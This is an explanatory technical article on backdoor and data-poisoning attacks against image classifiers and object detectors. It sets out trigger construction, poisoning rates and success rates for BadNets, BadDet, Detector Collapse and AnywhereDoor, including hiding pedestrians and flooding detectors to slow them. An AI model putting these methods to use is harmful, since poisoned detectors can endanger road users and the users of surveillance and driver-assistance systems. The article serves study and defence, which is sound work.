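# Backdoor attacks on object detectors and contrastive encoders, and how they differ from backdoors in image classifiers

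## Background: classifier backdoors, object detectors and contrastive encoders

A backdoor attack plants a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model during training. The model works as users expect on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a trigger (a pattern, object or arrangement that the attacker picked in advance), it outputs what the attacker chose. For example, a backdoored traffic-sign recogniser might read every sign correctly except stop signs with a yellow sticker, which it labels as speed limits. Routine testing is unlikely to expose the flaw because only the attacker knows the trigger.

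Researchers first developed backdoor attacks against image classifiers, which give one label per image, and later extended them to object detectors and encoders. An object detector outputs a list of labelled boxes, one for each car or pedestrian it finds, and driver-assistance and surveillance systems act on that list. An encoder turns an image or a piece of text into a vector (a list of numbers) rather than a label. Other developers build classifiers, detectors or search tools on those vectors, and each such use is called a downstream task. Many encoders are trained with contrastive learning, which does not require human labels.

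### The classifier attack

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the backdoor attack that later work built on. The attacker stamps a small pattern on copies of randomly chosen training images, changes the copies' labels to the target class (the class the attacker wants the model to output) and adds them to the training set. Training then runs as usual. To fit the stamped images, the network learns to associate the pattern with the target class, because nothing else in those images predicts their label.

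Their first experiment used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom-right corner as the trigger. They tested all 90 combinations of a source digit and a target digit. Error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than in an honestly trained network, and the network failed to assign the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of digits with the trigger. Some filters in the network's first layer had become dedicated to detecting the trigger.

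The second experiment used photographs of US traffic signs, with a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a Post-it note. With each trigger, the network labelled more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed limits. Average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2% with a backdoor and 90.0% without one. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. The network was an object detector, Faster R-CNN, but they scored it as a classifier, by the share of signs that received a given class.

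One formula covers most ways of adding a trigger. Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, write the poisoned image as

x_poisoned = α ⊗ x_trigger + (1 − α) ⊗ x

Here x is the clean image, ⊗ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and α is a mask of numbers between 0 and 1. The trigger replaces the image where α is 1 and leaves it unchanged where α is 0. A mask of ones inside a small square and zeros elsewhere gives the BadNets patch. A mask of 0.2 everywhere gives a faint overlay, so an image pixel of brightness 100 under a trigger pixel of brightness 255 becomes 0.2 × 255 + 0.8 × 100 = 131. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) tried such overlays, and masks shaped like a pair of glasses, on face recognition in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*.

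The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. An example is an image for a classifier, but papers on detectors may count either images or individual objects.

Two numbers then describe the result. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test images, and the attacker wants it to stay where it was. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test cases in which the attacker's intended output appears. For classifiers Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, give the exact form:

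ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

where f is the trained model, T the function that adds the trigger, t the target class and y the true class. The condition y ≠ t matters. Suppose a test set has ten classes of equal size and the target is "bird". A perfect classifier without any backdoor would label every triggered bird as a bird, and if those images counted, it would show an ASR of 10%.

### What the attacker controls

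In a data poisoning attack, the attacker can only add or alter training examples, while someone else chooses, trains and owns the network. Chen and colleagues study a stricter case, in which the attacker knows neither the network's architecture nor the rest of the training data. Adding 57 pictures with purple sunglasses drawn on the faces to a data set of about 600,000 face images was enough for an ASR above 90%. They had in mind an insider on a data-collection team, whereas Chan and colleagues assume an attacker who releases a poisoned data set on the internet and waits for somebody to train on it.

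An attacker with training control can also change the loss function or the weights. Gu and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker in *BadNets*, where a customer either hires a supplier to train a network or downloads a trained one, and accepts it if its accuracy on held-out images is high enough. Their attacker mainly poisoned the data, but also changed training settings in some runs to get the training error to converge. More recently, in *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) add a term to a detector's loss that penalises correct answers on triggered objects. They defend the stronger assumption by arguing that companies often outsource training or start from weights that others have published. A high ASR under training control is weak evidence of what an attacker who can only poison public data could achieve, so every reported ASR should be accompanied by its threat model.

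### Dirty labels and clean labels

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) divides poisoning attacks into two families by how they treat labels. In a dirty-label attack, such as BadNets, the attacker adds the trigger to images from outside the target class and labels them as the target class. For example, a photograph of a horse with the trigger added is labeled "bird". A person can see that the label is wrong, and even a fairly crude filter can catch some of these images. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to rank 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how poorly each label matched its image. The 300 worst matches included about 20 of the poisoned images.

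A clean-label attack adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. A naive version barely works. When Turner and colleagues restricted the BadNets attack to correctly labelled images, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class, even with 25% of the target class's images poisoned. The network can already learn to classify a correctly labelled bird from its ordinary features, so the loss on that image is small and learning the trigger would reduce it very little.

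To fix this, they made the poisoned images harder to classify before adding the trigger, either by blending them slightly towards another class with a generative model or by adding a small adversarial perturbation, a pixel change computed to raise another classifier's error. A person still sees a bird, but the bird's own features become less useful to the network, so it relies more on the trigger. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) summarizes the literature as showing that clean-label attacks generally need a higher poisoning rate and still reach a lower ASR.

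### How an object detector works

The annotation of a detector's training image lists a class and four coordinates for each box, which give its top-left and bottom-right corners. The detector's output has the same form, with a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each box.

A predicted box almost never matches the annotated one exactly, so researchers measure their overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels are offset sideways by 5 pixels, they share 50 pixels and together cover 150. Their IoU is therefore 0.33, which is below 0.5, a common threshold for a correct detection, even though half of each box lies inside the other.

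Detectors differ mainly in where their candidate boxes come from. Two-stage detectors first look for regions that might contain an object and then classify each region. In Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), a convolutional network turns the image into a grid of features. At each grid position, a small network scores whether each of nine reference boxes, called anchors, contains an object of any class, and adjusts the box's edges. The nine anchors combine three sizes and three shapes, and an image of 1000 by 600 pixels has about 20,000 anchors. In training, an anchor counts as an object if its IoU with an annotated box exceeds 0.7 (or is the highest of any anchor for that box) and as background if its IoU with every annotated box is below 0.3. The anchors in between do not affect the loss. The second stage assigns each remaining region a class or "background" and refines its box.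 Each anchor's score depends on a window 171 or 228 pixels wide, depending on the underlying network, so what is beside an object can affect how the detector treats it.

One-stage detectors skip the proposal step and predict classes and boxes in one pass. *You Only Look Once* (2015), the first of the YOLO series, divides the image into a grid and uses the cell containing an object's centre to detect that object. Each cell predicts several boxes, each with a confidence that represents the probability that the box contains an object, multiplied by the expected IoU with that object. The cell also predicts the probability of each class, given that there is an object, and the detector multiplies this by a box's confidence to get the box's score for that class. For example, a confidence of 0.8 and a probability of 0.9 for "car" give the box a car score of 0.72.

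Both designs produce many overlapping boxes for a single object, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. Ren and colleagues apply NMS to their proposals at a threshold of 0.7, which leaves about 2,000 per image. On the final detections, NMS usually runs separately for each class, so a "stop sign" box and a "speed limit" box on the same sign can both survive. Dunnett and colleagues therefore report a true detection rate (TDR) alongside ASR. TDR is the share of triggered objects that the detector still finds under their correct class.

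Transformer detectors do not use anchors or NMS. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) presented the first well-known one, DETR. It has a fixed number of output slots, each with its own learned starting vector, or "object query", and each slot can use information from the whole image. There are far more slots than objects in a typical image (photographs in COCO, the standard benchmark, contain about seven). During training, an algorithm pairs each annotated object with exactly one slot, choosing the pairing with the lowest total mismatch in class and position. The remaining slots must output a special class, "no object". Because only one slot is matched to each object, the network learns not to detect the same object twice.

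A detector thus learns to predict background, meaning that a box contains no object. Faster R-CNN and DETR have an explicit class for background. Many others, including YOLO, score each class independently and treat a box as background when all its class scores are low. An attacker can target the background prediction as well as the class labels. Chan and colleagues defined four basic detector attacks, which make the detector invent an object, miss one, relabel the object near the trigger, or relabel every object in the image.

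The standard accuracy score for object detectors is mean average precision (mAP), the mean of the average precision over all classes. For each class, the evaluator sorts all predicted boxes by confidence and goes down the list. A box is correct if it overlaps an annotated object of that class with sufficient IoU and no earlier box has been matched to that object. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, recall is the share of objects found so far, and average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose an image set contains two dogs, and the detector's three dog boxes, in order of confidence, are right, wrong and right. Precision is 1 when recall reaches 1/2 and 2/3 when recall reaches 1, so the average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83.

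Chan and colleagues compute mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, while COCO's main score averages over several thresholds. Good detectors score far below typical classifier accuracies. Dunnett and colleagues list clean COCO scores of 37.0 for Faster R-CNN and 50.4 for DINO, a 2022 transformer detector unrelated to the self-supervised encoders DINO and DINOv2.

### How contrastive training works

A classifier usually has an encoder, which turns the image into a vector, and a small final part, which turns the vector into a class. Ordinary supervised training fits both at once and needs a label for every image. Contrastive training fits only the encoder, by teaching it which inputs belong together.

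When contrastive training uses only images, the training program usually makes two altered copies, or views, of each image in a batch by taking a random crop, resizing it, and perhaps flipping it and shifting its colours. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and views of different images form negative pairs. The encoder learns to give similar vectors to the views in a positive pair and dissimilar vectors to those in a negative pair. Much of what the encoder learns comes from the random crops. If one crop shows a dog's head and the other its back legs, the encoder can match them only by detecting something they share, such as fur, or by learning that such heads and legs occur together.

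The most common loss function for this is InfoNCE, which Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, give for a method called SimCLR. For one view it is

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

where s⁺ is the similarity between the view and its positive partner, each s⁻ is its similarity to a negative, and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. With vectors of length one, similarity runs from −1 to 1. The fraction can be read as the probability of picking the right partner out of a line-up.

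With τ = 0.5, a positive similarity of 0.8 and two negatives at 0.2 and 0.1, the exponentials are 4.95, 1.49 and 1.22, the fraction is 4.95/7.67 = 0.65, and the loss is 0.44. If the first negative's similarity rises to 0.8, equal to the positive's, the fraction falls to 0.45 and the loss rises to 0.81, so training pushes that negative away and pulls the positive closer. The loss contains no class labels, so two photographs of different dogs count as a negative pair. The encoder places dogs near one another only because they share features that survive cropping. Some methods, such as BYOL, which Li and colleagues also study, train on positive pairs alone.

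CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, applies the same idea to images and text. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and was trained on 400 million images with captions from the internet. The positive pair is an image and its own caption. A batch of four images and their captions has sixteen possible combinations, four positive and twelve negative. The loss measures how well the model matches each image to its caption and each caption to its image, and averages the two results. The captions partly serve the purpose of a classifier's labels, though nobody has to assign classes.

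One way to build a classifier on a finished encoder is to train a linear probe, which keeps the encoder fixed and trains a single linear layer on the vectors it outputs for a modest number of labelled images. A ResNet-18 encoder, a small standard network, outputs 512 numbers per image, so a probe for ten classes has only 5,130 parameters to learn (512 × 10 weights plus ten offsets). Fine-tuning also updates the encoder's own weights.

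With CLIP, a developer can also do zero-shot classification, which needs no labelled images. The developer writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", runs the sentences through the text encoder, and assigns each image to the class whose sentence vector is most similar to the image's vector. The developer can change the list of classes without any training.

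### Six assumptions behind the classifier backdoor

The attack that Gu and colleagues described, and the methods for measuring and catching it that grew up around it, rest on six assumptions.

1. There is one output per image. The attacker has a single answer to change, and the trigger, wherever it sits, concerns the image as a whole.
2. The attacker sets the label. In a dirty-label attack the attacker writes it; in a clean-label attack the attacker gets it by choosing images that already have it.
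3. The trigger reaches the model much as it did in training. The bright pixel on a test digit sits in the same corner, at the same size, as the bright pixel on the training digits.
4. One number measures success. A classifier that outputs the target class has, by the same act, stopped outputting the true one, so ASR captures both.
5. The target class already exists in the poisoned model. "Speed limit" is one of the network's outputs before the attacker adds a single image, and the poisoned examples tie the trigger to that output.
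6. Poisoned examples stand out from clean ones. In a poisoned classifier the loss on poisoned images usually falls faster than the loss on clean images, and the two groups often form separate clusters among the network's internal vectors. Many defences look for one of these signs.

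## Attack goals when a model outputs a list of boxes

A backdoor in a classifier can only swap one label for another. With a detector, an attacker can add a box to the output list, delete one, change its class or move it. *ODPure* (2026), a defence paper, groups the common goals into misclassification (right box, wrong class), disappearance (no box where there is an object) and generation (a box where there is nothing). When an image contains several objects, the attacker also has to decide which of them the trigger should affect.

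### The four BadDet attacks on one street scene

Chan and colleagues defined each of their four attacks as an edit to a training image plus an edit to its annotations. In their main experiments the trigger is a chessboard pattern and the target class is "person". Take a photograph 640 pixels wide and 480 high that shows two people and a car. It has three annotations:

- person, (100, 200) to (160, 380)
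- person, (230, 210) to (290, 370)
- car, (360, 240) to (600, 400)

| Attack | Position of the trigger | Annotations after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Object generation | Anywhere in the image | Two people, the car, and a third "person" around the trigger |
| Regional misclassification | Top-left corner of the car's box | Two people, and a "person" with the car's coordinates |
| Global misclassification | Top-left corner of the image | Two people, and a "person" with the car's coordinates |
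| Object disappearance | Top-left corner of each person's box | The car |

In the generation attack, the attacker adds a box centred on the trigger. Chan and colleagues used a trigger of 9 by 9 pixels and a box of 30 by 60. If the trigger lands on empty road with its corner at (320, 420), its centre is at (324.5, 424.5). The attacker then adds a box labelled "person" from (309.5, 394.5) to (339.5, 454.5) and leaves the three true annotations unchanged.

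In a poisoned training image, the regional attack puts a trigger on every object outside the target class and changes that object's class, but not its coordinates. The global attack changes the annotations in the same way but uses a single trigger in the corner of the image, however many objects there are. If the target class were "car" and a test image showed two pedestrians, an attacker with a regional backdoor could put a trigger on one of them, and the detector would label only that pedestrian as a car. A global trigger would make it label both as cars.

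In the disappearance attack, the attacker deletes every object of the target class from the annotations, so "target class" here means the class to hide. Armory's *Object Detection Poisoning*, which documents a toolkit that includes all four attacks, calls this the "source class". All four attacks are dirty-label data poisoning.

### What the attacks achieved, and why inventing an object is easiest

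Chan and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on poisoned versions of COCO, which has 80 classes, and PASCAL VOC, which has 20. They poisoned 10% of the images for generation, 20% for disappearance and 30% for each kind of misclassification. For generation, ASR is the share of triggers on which the detector reported the intended object. For misclassification, it is the share of other objects that the detector relabelled as people. For disappearance, it is the share of people the detector no longer reported. A box counted only if its confidence and IoU both exceeded 0.5.

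| ASR (%) | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | 98.1 | 95.4 | 98.3 | 95.8 |
| Regional misclassification | 88.2 | 62.8 | 75.7 | 59.4 |
| Global misclassification | 61.5 | 47.4 | 75.7 (doubtful) | 48.5 |
| Object disappearance | 67.3 | 80.0 | 55.3 | 57.4 |

The doubtful figure is probably a copying error. The preprint gives a rate of 75.7% for both regional and global misclassification with YOLOv3 on VOC, but Chan and colleagues write that the global rate is always lower for the same model and data set. Their other scores agree with the text. Average precision for the target class on triggered images was 70.5 for the regional attack and 53.0 for the global one.

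These are the attackers' own measurements from 2022. They also don't show whether the detector still reported the car as a car next to the false person, so Dunnett and colleagues add TDR.

Generation had the highest ASR in every column, with the lowest poisoning rate and the smallest trigger. The detector's task is easy in this attack because the trigger always looks the same and always sits in the middle of the box the detector should produce, and nothing else in that box suggests a different class. In effect, the attacker has added a chessboard pattern to the "person" class. The false "person" boxes had an average confidence above 0.95.

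In the other attacks, the trigger has to override the detector's response to a real object. A car with a trigger on its corner still has the wheels and windows that the detector has learned to associate with cars from thousands of clean images. Chan and colleagues attribute the lower rates of regional misclassification on COCO to its many small objects, which the detector often misses with or without a trigger.

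Distance also makes the global attack harder. In Faster R-CNN, a trigger in the corner of the image lies outside the window of any anchor on the far side. Cheng, Shen and colleagues observe in their paper on *ODSCAN*, a method for finding backdoors in detectors, that in most detectors a trigger cannot reliably affect a distant object.

People disappear from the detector's output because of the backdoor, not because the trigger covers part of them. When Chan and colleagues pasted the same triggers into images for detectors without a backdoor, those detectors lost fewer than 5% of the objects. In the backdoored detectors, people who vanished had an average confidence below 0.22, against more than 0.75 without the trigger, so few of them can have been just under the cut-off of 0.5.

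Chan and colleagues also repeated the experiments with "sheep", a much rarer class, as the target. On VOC with Faster R-CNN, generation reached 98.7%, regional misclassification 85.2% and global misclassification 69.4%, all close to or above the results for "person". Disappearance fell from 67.3% to 37.2%. They conclude that disappearance needs many examples of the class it hides. This is plausible, because an attacker can only delete a sheep from an image that contains one. But the poisoning rate in this run was 1% instead of 20%, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a rare class from that of fewer poisoned images.

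### Disappearance as misclassification to "background"

These goals reduce to the familiar classifier attack because a detector scores far more boxes than it reports. Cheng and colleagues give the example of SSD, a one-stage detector that produces 8,732 candidate boxes for a 300 by 300 pixel image. On COCO, about eight per image remain after the detector drops low-confidence boxes and applies NMS. The rest are background, and they cover almost every place where an object could be.

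A pedestrian disappears when the candidate box around them changes from "person" to "background". A false pedestrian appears when a background candidate changes to "person". A box that seems to move is both at once: the original candidate becomes background and a neighbouring one takes over the label. Cheng and colleagues express all of this with two conditions on D(x ⊕ t), the detector's final list for image x with trigger t:

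(b, v) ∉ D(x ⊕ t)

(F(b, b_t), y) ∈ D(x ⊕ t)

Here b is the victim object's box, v is its true class, b_t is the trigger's box, y is the class the attacker wants, and F gives the position of the false box. A disappearance attack uses only the condition on the left-out entry (b, v). A generation attack uses only the condition on the false entry, with F equal to b_t if the false object sits on the trigger. Misclassification uses both conditions, with F equal to b. Shifting a box also uses both, but with y equal to v and F equal to b plus a fixed offset.

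This lets Cheng and colleagues search a suspect model for different kinds of backdoor with one procedure, and lets Dunnett and colleagues use a single penalty on the true class for both relabelling and disappearance.

To make an object disappear from the output of Faster R-CNN or DETR, an attacker can use "background" as the target label, just as they would use "speed limit" in a classifier. Deleting a pedestrian's annotation has this effect in training. In Faster R-CNN, for example, anchors on the pedestrian no longer overlap any annotated box, so they are treated as examples of background. YOLOv3 has no background class, so the attacker has to push the box's confidence or all of its class scores below the cut-off. Whether the object disappears therefore depends partly on where the user sets that cut-off.

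Even with an explicit background class, misclassifying one candidate is usually not enough to hide an object. Several candidates overlap each pedestrian, and if the best one is classified as background, NMS keeps the next best. Suppose twelve candidates cover a pedestrian and the trigger turns each into background with 95% probability, independently of the others. The chance that it turns all twelve into background is 0.95^12, or about 54%. To make the detector report a pedestrian that isn't there, the attacker needs to change only one candidate. If the trigger turned each of twelve background candidates into "person" with just 20% probability, at least one would change 93% of the time. Real candidates cover much the same pixels and tend to change together, so the gap between the two attacks is smaller than this, but it is in the same direction as in Chan and colleagues' results. Attacking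 DETR is closest to plain misclassification because DETR learns to use one output slot per object.

### Targeted, untargeted and scene-level goals

In a classifier, a targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. In a detector, the role of the chosen class depends on the attack's goal. The attack paper *DETOUR* (2026) defines targeted disappearance as suppressing all objects of one class, and targeted generation as making the detector report nonexistent objects of one class. Untargeted generation produces false objects of any class. Targeted misclassification can involve both a source class, whose objects the detector mislabels, and a target class, which it assigns to them. By these definitions, all four BadDet attacks are targeted, though both misclassification attacks can mislabel objects of any class.

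An untargeted attacker may just want the detector to stop working. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack scene-level when one trigger disrupts detection across the whole image, with no fixed pairing of source and target classes. Its main example comes from *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which introduces two such attacks, Sponge and Blinding.

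Both require the attacker to control training. Zhang and colleagues leave the annotations unchanged and add a second loss that trains the detector to fail on images with the trigger. The ordinary loss still trains it to detect objects correctly in clean images, and an optimisation method adjusts the balance between the two losses during training.

Sponge floods the output with false objects. Its loss has three parts:

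- One raises the probability that each region contains an object.
- One raises the class scores of the candidate boxes, so that they pass the confidence filter.
- One shrinks the boxes, so that NMS deletes fewer of them.

Shrinking the boxes keeps NMS from removing them. For example, two square boxes, 40 pixels wide and offset sideways by 10 pixels, have an IoU of 0.6, so NMS with a threshold of 0.5 would remove one. If both shrink to 10 pixels wide around the same centres, they no longer overlap and NMS keeps both.

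The flood also slows the detector down. NMS compares each box it keeps with all those remaining, so if no boxes overlap, 100 boxes need 4,950 comparisons and 1,000 boxes need 499,500. This growth is quadratic, though Zhang and colleagues call it factorial. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, the attack raised YOLOv5's time for a COCO image from 6.3 to 137.5 milliseconds, cutting its speed from about 159 frames per second to 7. On a CPU, the time rose from 99 to 691 milliseconds. The delay alone could make a driver-assistance system fail, and ASR does not measure this harm.

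Blinding instead lowers the probability that any region contains an object and spreads the class probabilities as evenly as possible. With ten classes, an even spread gives each class a probability of 0.1, which is too low to pass most confidence filters, so the detector outputs few or no boxes.

Zhang and colleagues tested the Sponge and Blinding attacks on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5, with a poisoning rate of 10% and one trigger, covering 1/64 of the image, at a random position. Without a backdoor, Faster R-CNN had an mAP, averaged over several IoU thresholds, of 37.4 on clean COCO images and 33.2 on images with the trigger. With a backdoor, it scored about 36 on clean images, but only 0.4 on triggered images after Sponge and 6.6 after Blinding. YOLOv5 scored 2.1 and 8.5 on triggered images after the same two attacks. The part of the loss for whether a region contains an object mattered most,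 which fits the view that background is a detector's weak point.

They also report that their attacks lowered mAP much further than BadDet's, but this comparison deserves little weight because it measures Chan and colleagues' data poisoning against a goal it wasn't designed for, and tests the regional attack with a single trigger that may not touch any object. It is also unclear why Zhang and colleagues' version of the generation attack reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP on triggered COCO images to 17.0. A false person can only hurt average precision for "person", one of 80 classes, so it can lower the mean by at most 1.25 points. Their version must have done more than add false people.

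Scene-level attacks have also worked in later research. To test a defence, Wang and colleagues trained YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN models with three kinds of scene-level backdoor. They kept a backdoored model only if its mAP at an IoU of 0.5 was above 0.6 on clean images and below 0.05 on triggered ones. Because they discarded the failures, their collection shows that such models exist but not how often an attempt succeeds.

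### AnywhereDoor: choosing the goal at test time

In the attacks described so far, the attacker fixes the goal before training. An attacker who plants a disappearance backdoor for people cannot later use it to hide buses. In *AnywhereDoor*, Lu, Shan and colleagues (2024) trained detectors that respond to many different triggers, each with its own effect, so the attacker can choose an effect for each image. The attacker must control training, and then releases the trained detector, for instance through an online model library.

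AnywhereDoor supports five kinds of goal. On the street scene, the annotations would change as follows:

- Untargeted removal deletes everything and leaves an empty list.
- Targeted removal deletes one class. With "person" as the source, only the car remains.
- Untargeted misclassification gives each object the next class in the data set's own order. In VOC's alphabetical list, the two people become potted plants and the car becomes a cat.
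- Targeted misclassification turns one class into another. With "person" to "car", the list has three cars.
- Untargeted generation adds a copy of each object with a slightly different position and size, so the list has six entries.

Lu and colleagues count K² − K + 4 possible attack goals for a detector with K classes, which is 384 for VOC and 6,324 for COCO. They add K targeted removals, three untargeted goals and (K − 1)² targeted misclassifications. The last term is too small, because each of the K source classes can be turned into any of the K − 1 others. That makes K(K − 1) pairs, or 380 for VOC, where their formula gives 361. The correct total is K² + 3, which is 403 goals for VOC and 6,403 for COCO.

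A detector cannot memorise thousands of unrelated triggers without losing either its accuracy or the backdoor. When Lu and colleagues adapted the BadNets attack to this setting, with a separate trigger for each goal, targeted misclassification succeeded only 9.7% of the time. They avoid this problem by building every goal from two components, removal and generation. The attacker fills in two lists of K zeros and ones, one for the classes to remove and one for the classes to generate. To turn people into cars, the attacker sets "person" to one in the removal list and "car" to one in the generation list. This applies Cheng and colleagues' pair of conditions, since misclassifying an object means removing one entry from the output and adding another in its place.

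A small network, the trigger generator, turns each of the two lists into a pattern and adds the two patterns together. The generator and the detector train together with the ordinary detection loss, on images whose annotations match the chosen goal. The detector has to learn K + 1 removal patterns, K + 1 generation patterns and how they combine. That makes 42 patterns instead of 403 for VOC, and 162 instead of 6,403 for COCO.

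Lu and colleagues then had to get the pattern to every part of the image. Classifier attacks that support many goals often spread one large pattern over the whole picture, but a detector classifies regions, and a region may contain only a meaningless fragment of that pattern. AnywhereDoor therefore repeats a patch of 30 by 30 pixels across the image. An image of 1,000 by 600 pixels holds 660 complete copies, so any region of reasonable size contains at least one. Each pixel changes by at most 5% of the brightness range, which makes the pattern hard to see. The attacker must be able to alter the digital image before it reaches the detector, because a sticker in the scene cannot add a faint pattern to the whole frame.

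The remaining problem is class imbalance. VOC contains 21 times as many people as buses, and people appear in photographs of almost everything else. If the current goal is to remove chairs and the training image shows a person on a chair, the person's annotation stays. The detector is then trained to detect people while a trigger is present, which weakens the backdoor for goals that involve people. Lu and colleagues poison half of each training batch and choose those images with two weights. One favours images with common classes, whose backdoors they found hardest to plant, and the other disfavours images in which a common class appears but isn't the target.

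The table below gives results for three detectors. The figures in brackets are the clean mAP of the same detector without a backdoor, and the other columns give ASR in percent.

| Data set and detector | Clean mAP | Remove all | Remove one class | Mislabel all | One class into another | Generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | 53.1 (55.9) | 97.5 | 86.2 | 97.8 | 80.6 | 88.8 |
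| VOC, DETR | 61.0 (63.9) | 96.6 | 91.1 | 99.6 | 83.0 | 98.3 |
| VOC, YOLOv3 | 38.1 (40.0) | 99.9 | 97.5 | 95.6 | 52.2 | 50.7 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 29.2 (31.9) | 97.1 | 54.1 | 98.9 | 58.0 | 98.1 |
| COCO, DETR | 22.0 (25.2) | 94.9 | 55.5 | 98.6 | 59.6 | 99.3 |
| COCO, YOLOv3 | 26.1 (27.3) | 96.5 | 54.7 | 79.6 | 31.4 | 49.0 |

Untargeted removal works in almost every setting. Targeted goals are harder, and their ASR drops sharply on COCO, which has four times as many classes as VOC. For example, ASR for removing one class falls from 86–98% on VOC to about 55% on COCO. YOLOv3 resists generation and targeted misclassification better than the other two detectors. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because of its different structure, but they do not confirm it. When they left out the split into removal and generation, ASR fell for every goal, while leaving out the tiling or the batch selection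 mainly lowered it for the targeted ones.

Clean accuracy fell by only 1.2 to 3.2 points, but DETR's 3.2-point drop on COCO was about an eighth of its original 25.2. The COCO detectors were also weak even without a backdoor, perhaps because Lu and colleagues shrank the images to 500 by 300 pixels. Their clean Faster R-CNN scored 31.9, while Dunnett and colleagues list 37.0.

Some of the success rates rest on narrow tests or loose criteria. Lu and colleagues present targeted misclassification as an average over all possible pairs of classes, but according to their appendix they used only five classes (person, car, bus, bicycle and motorbike), which allows 20 pairs rather than 380. An image counts as a success for generation if the detector reports even one more box than it did without the trigger. For untargeted misclassification, their algorithm counts an object as mislabelled if no box of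 its original class remains, so an object that vanishes altogether also counts. In their tests of defences, pruning, which removes rarely active neurons, cut clean mAP from 53.1 to 18.3 and targeted misclassification from 80.6% to 9.1%. Untargeted misclassification still had a success rate of 90.0%, possibly because vanished objects were counted.

ASR also doesn't measure damage to everything else in the picture. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that targeted attacks sometimes disturb objects of other classes, especially when the attack involves a common class such as "person". The attacker also cannot single out one object within a class, so AnywhereDoor can hide every person in the street scene but not only the one next to the car.

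## What counts as a successful attack on a detector

A classifier that labels a triggered dog "bird" no longer labels it "dog", but a detector can report both a bird and a dog in the same place. Dunnett and colleagues re-ran several published attacks in 2026 and found that this happens often. They also found that mAP on triggered images, the usual evidence for disappearance attacks, can fall enough to suggest success while the detector still finds most of the objects. They compared these attacks with their own, BadDet+, so their choices of set-up matter as much as their figures.

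### The correct box can survive beside the false one

In a regional misclassification attack, the attack success rate (ASR) counts the triggered objects that get a box of the target class, whether or not the detector also keeps the original label. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* that a trigger only has to push one wrong class above the confidence cut-off to add a false label, but has to push every class below it to hide an object.

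Suppose a triggered car gets a "person" score of 0.9 and a "car" score of 0.6, and the cut-off is 0.5. Both scores pass, and class-by-class NMS keeps both boxes. In Faster R-CNN, the class probabilities of a single candidate box add up to 1, so one candidate cannot have both scores, but two neighbouring candidates on the same car can have one each.

TDR, the share of triggered objects that the detector still finds under their correct class, shows how often this happens. Call ASR A and TDR T, and let R be the share of objects that the attack really relabelled, meaning that the false box is there and the correct one is gone. R equals A minus the share of objects with both boxes. That share cannot exceed T, so R is at least A − T. R also cannot exceed A, or the share of objects whose correct box is gone, which is 1 − T. Together:

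max(0, A − T) ≤ R ≤ min(A, 1 − T)

Dunnett and colleagues measured an ASR of 99.45% and a TDR of 75.94% for the original BadDet attack on COCO with FCOS, a one-stage detector without anchors. R therefore lies between 23.51% and 24.06%, so the attack relabelled about one object in four despite its near-perfect ASR. BadDet+ had an ASR of 99.28% and a TDR of 2.78%, which puts R between 96.50% and 97.22%. The last column below gives the same bounds for all three detectors in the COCO test.

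| Detector | Attack | ASR (%) | TDR (%) | Really relabelled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | BadDet | 99.5 | 75.9 | 23.5–24.1 |
| FCOS | BadDet+ | 99.3 | 2.8 | 96.5–97.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | BadDet | 99.5 | 44.7 | 54.7–55.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | BadDet+ | 99.5 | 3.2 | 96.3–96.8 |
| DINO | BadDet | 99.3 | 58.3 | 40.9–41.7 |
| DINO | BadDet+ | 97.3 | 1.5 | 95.7–97.3 |

In 2022, Chan and colleagues indirectly checked whether correct boxes disappear when the trigger is present. They scored the output on triggered images against the true labels, and on COCO the mAP of Faster R-CNN fell to 5.3, from 36.1 on clean images. False "person" boxes lower the average precision of only one of the 80 classes, so a fall this large suggests that many correct boxes had disappeared.

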